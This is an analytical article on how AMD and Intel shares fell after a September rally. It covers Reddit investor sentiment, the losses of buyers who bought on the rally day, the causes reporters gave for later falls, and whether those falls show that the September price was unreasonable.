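Small investors on Reddit were wary before AMD's results. On 2 November a member of r/wallstreetbets posted an excited message about Lisa Su, but a popular reply predicted that the shares would sell off whatever AMD reported, since "that's the pattern at the moment". The next morning, 24/7 Wall St. classed opinion on AMD as split and opinion on Intel, which had just had its worst month on record, as bearish.

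After the results, AMD was the most discussed share on Reddit, with 603 comments, but opinion was still split. By the morning of 5 November the count had fallen to 186 and the sentiment label had changed to bullish. 24/7 Wall St. took this as a sign that Reddit's enthusiasm for AI was not fading. But the doubters may simply have stopped commenting, since the number of comments had dropped by more than two-thirds. The count also came before most of the day's losses.

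These posts don't show whether small investors bought, sold or held on as AMD fell. 70 million shares changed hands that day, and small investors may have been among the buyers. Luo, Ravina and colleagues found that small investors tend to buy after very bad earnings news, but AMD's earnings had been good, and the fall came two days later for another reason. The skeptical replies suggest that some people who talked about AMD every day had noticed that good news no longer lifted the price.

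### What a buyer on 21 September lost

The next table shows what $1,000 invested at the close on the day of the rally was worth in early November.

| Investment | 4 November | 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | $794 | $657 |
| Intel | About $480 | About $430 |
| Chip index | About $826 | About $725 |

By 5 November, AMD's buyers had lost 34%, about 7 percentage points more than the index, which fell 27.5%. AMD usually moves more than the index, and at a sensitivity of 1.5 it would have been expected to fall about 41%, so by that standard it did rather well. This comparison is rough, because sensitivities estimated from single days don't apply precisely over six weeks. Without adjusting for sensitivity, one could argue that the shares had lost whatever Muse added, since the 7-point gap is slightly larger than the biggest estimate of AMD's unexplained gain on 21 September.

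Intel lost about 57%, far more than its usual sensitivity would predict. Most of the difference probably comes from its PC forecast. The losses weren't limited to people who bought in the September rally. Somebody who bought Intel at the end of June had lost $597 of every $1,000 by early November, according to *The Investor Who Bought Intel at the End of June Is Down* (Beren, 2026).

Buying AMD on Friday 18 September, the last trading day before the rally, instead of Monday would not have helped investors much. Shares bought on Friday for about $560 had lost 28% of their value by 5 November. Shares bought on Monday had lost $211 each, and Monday's rise accounted for only about $56 of that. The other three-quarters of the loss was a fall below Friday's price, which affected everyone who owned AMD.

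The size of the loss also depends on the date chosen. Someone who bought on Monday was up 5.5% on 6 October, down 34% on 5 November, down only 5% a week later and down 38% on the morning of 25 November. It would be unreasonable to change one's judgement of the September price each time.

### What the falls prove about the September price

The table lists the causes reporters gave for the main falls. The cause for 19 November comes from Phillips (2026), *AMD Just Plunged Almost 8%, Lost $67 Billion and Kept Falling*.

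| Fall | Reported cause |
|---|---|
| Intel, 30 October, nearly 30% | Weak PC demand |
| AMD, 5 November, 17.3% | Fear of limits on data centers |
| AMD, 13 November, 8.4% | Nvidia's role in financing AI after Huang's resignation |
| AMD, 19 November, almost 8% | A short seller's report about China, and investors selling to buy Anthropic's newly listed shares |
| AMD, 24 November, 8.9% | A US trade blacklist that included a customer of Nvidia |

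None of these causes is about Muse. Two of them, on 5 and 13 November, are about AI spending in general. Limits on data centers would affect Muse by leaving Meta fewer places to put servers, but they would not reduce the number of processors each user needs.

Interest rates don't explain the falls well either. In early November, cheaper oil was pulling long-term rates down. Cramer credited this with lifting banks and retailers, but chip shares still fell. Inflation was one of several worries behind the losses of 25 November, but International Business Times gave more weight to the blacklist and noted that 30 of 32 other large chip companies had fallen with AMD the day before.

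A fall after the purchase doesn't by itself show that the buyer paid too much, because a share price has to reflect both good and bad outcomes. Suppose investors in September saw a 20% chance that politicians would restrict data centers, which would make AMD worth $400 a share, and an 80% chance that they wouldn't, which would make it worth $670. The fair price would be $616, almost exactly what AMD cost. If the restrictions then came, the buyer would lose 35% even though the price had been fair. Likewise, AMD's record in October didn't prove that the September price was sensible.

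A better test is what buyers could have known when they paid. They could not have foreseen Huang's resignation or which companies would be blacklisted. They could have known that an election was coming and that many towns opposed data centers, but not whether these risks would come true. To show that the price was unreasonable, a critic would need evidence that investors gave these risks too little weight in September, which can't be inferred from the fall alone.

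Some investors saw the falls as the end of an ordinary chip cycle. That would be a stronger criticism of September's buyers, because such cycles have happened before. Thierry Borgeat, whose chart Lange described, counted a peak in chip shares roughly every two years since 2020, though four peaks are very few to base a rule on. In a shortage, customers order more than they need and chipmakers expand, then orders stop while everyone uses up their stock. AMD's growing inventory fits this pattern, but it could also be explained by a normal product launch. Micron said customers had already committed to more than 75% of its shipments for the next fiscal year, which would make a sudden stop less likely.

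AMD's own history is more worrying for shareholders. Since 1980, the shares had fallen at least 35% from a record on six other occasions, and each time they lost another 41% to 95% before they stopped falling, according to International Business Times. Those falls give some indication of how far AMD can drop once it starts falling, but little indication of what it was worth in September.

Buyers of Intel's stock had more warning. PC shipments had already fallen 4% in the second quarter, and memory prices were rising well before the rally. Tan said on his October call that the decline had accelerated over the previous two months, so it was under way on the day investors added $70 billion to Intel's value. They did not have his forecast, but they could have asked how expensive memory would affect a company that still earned more from PCs than from data centers.
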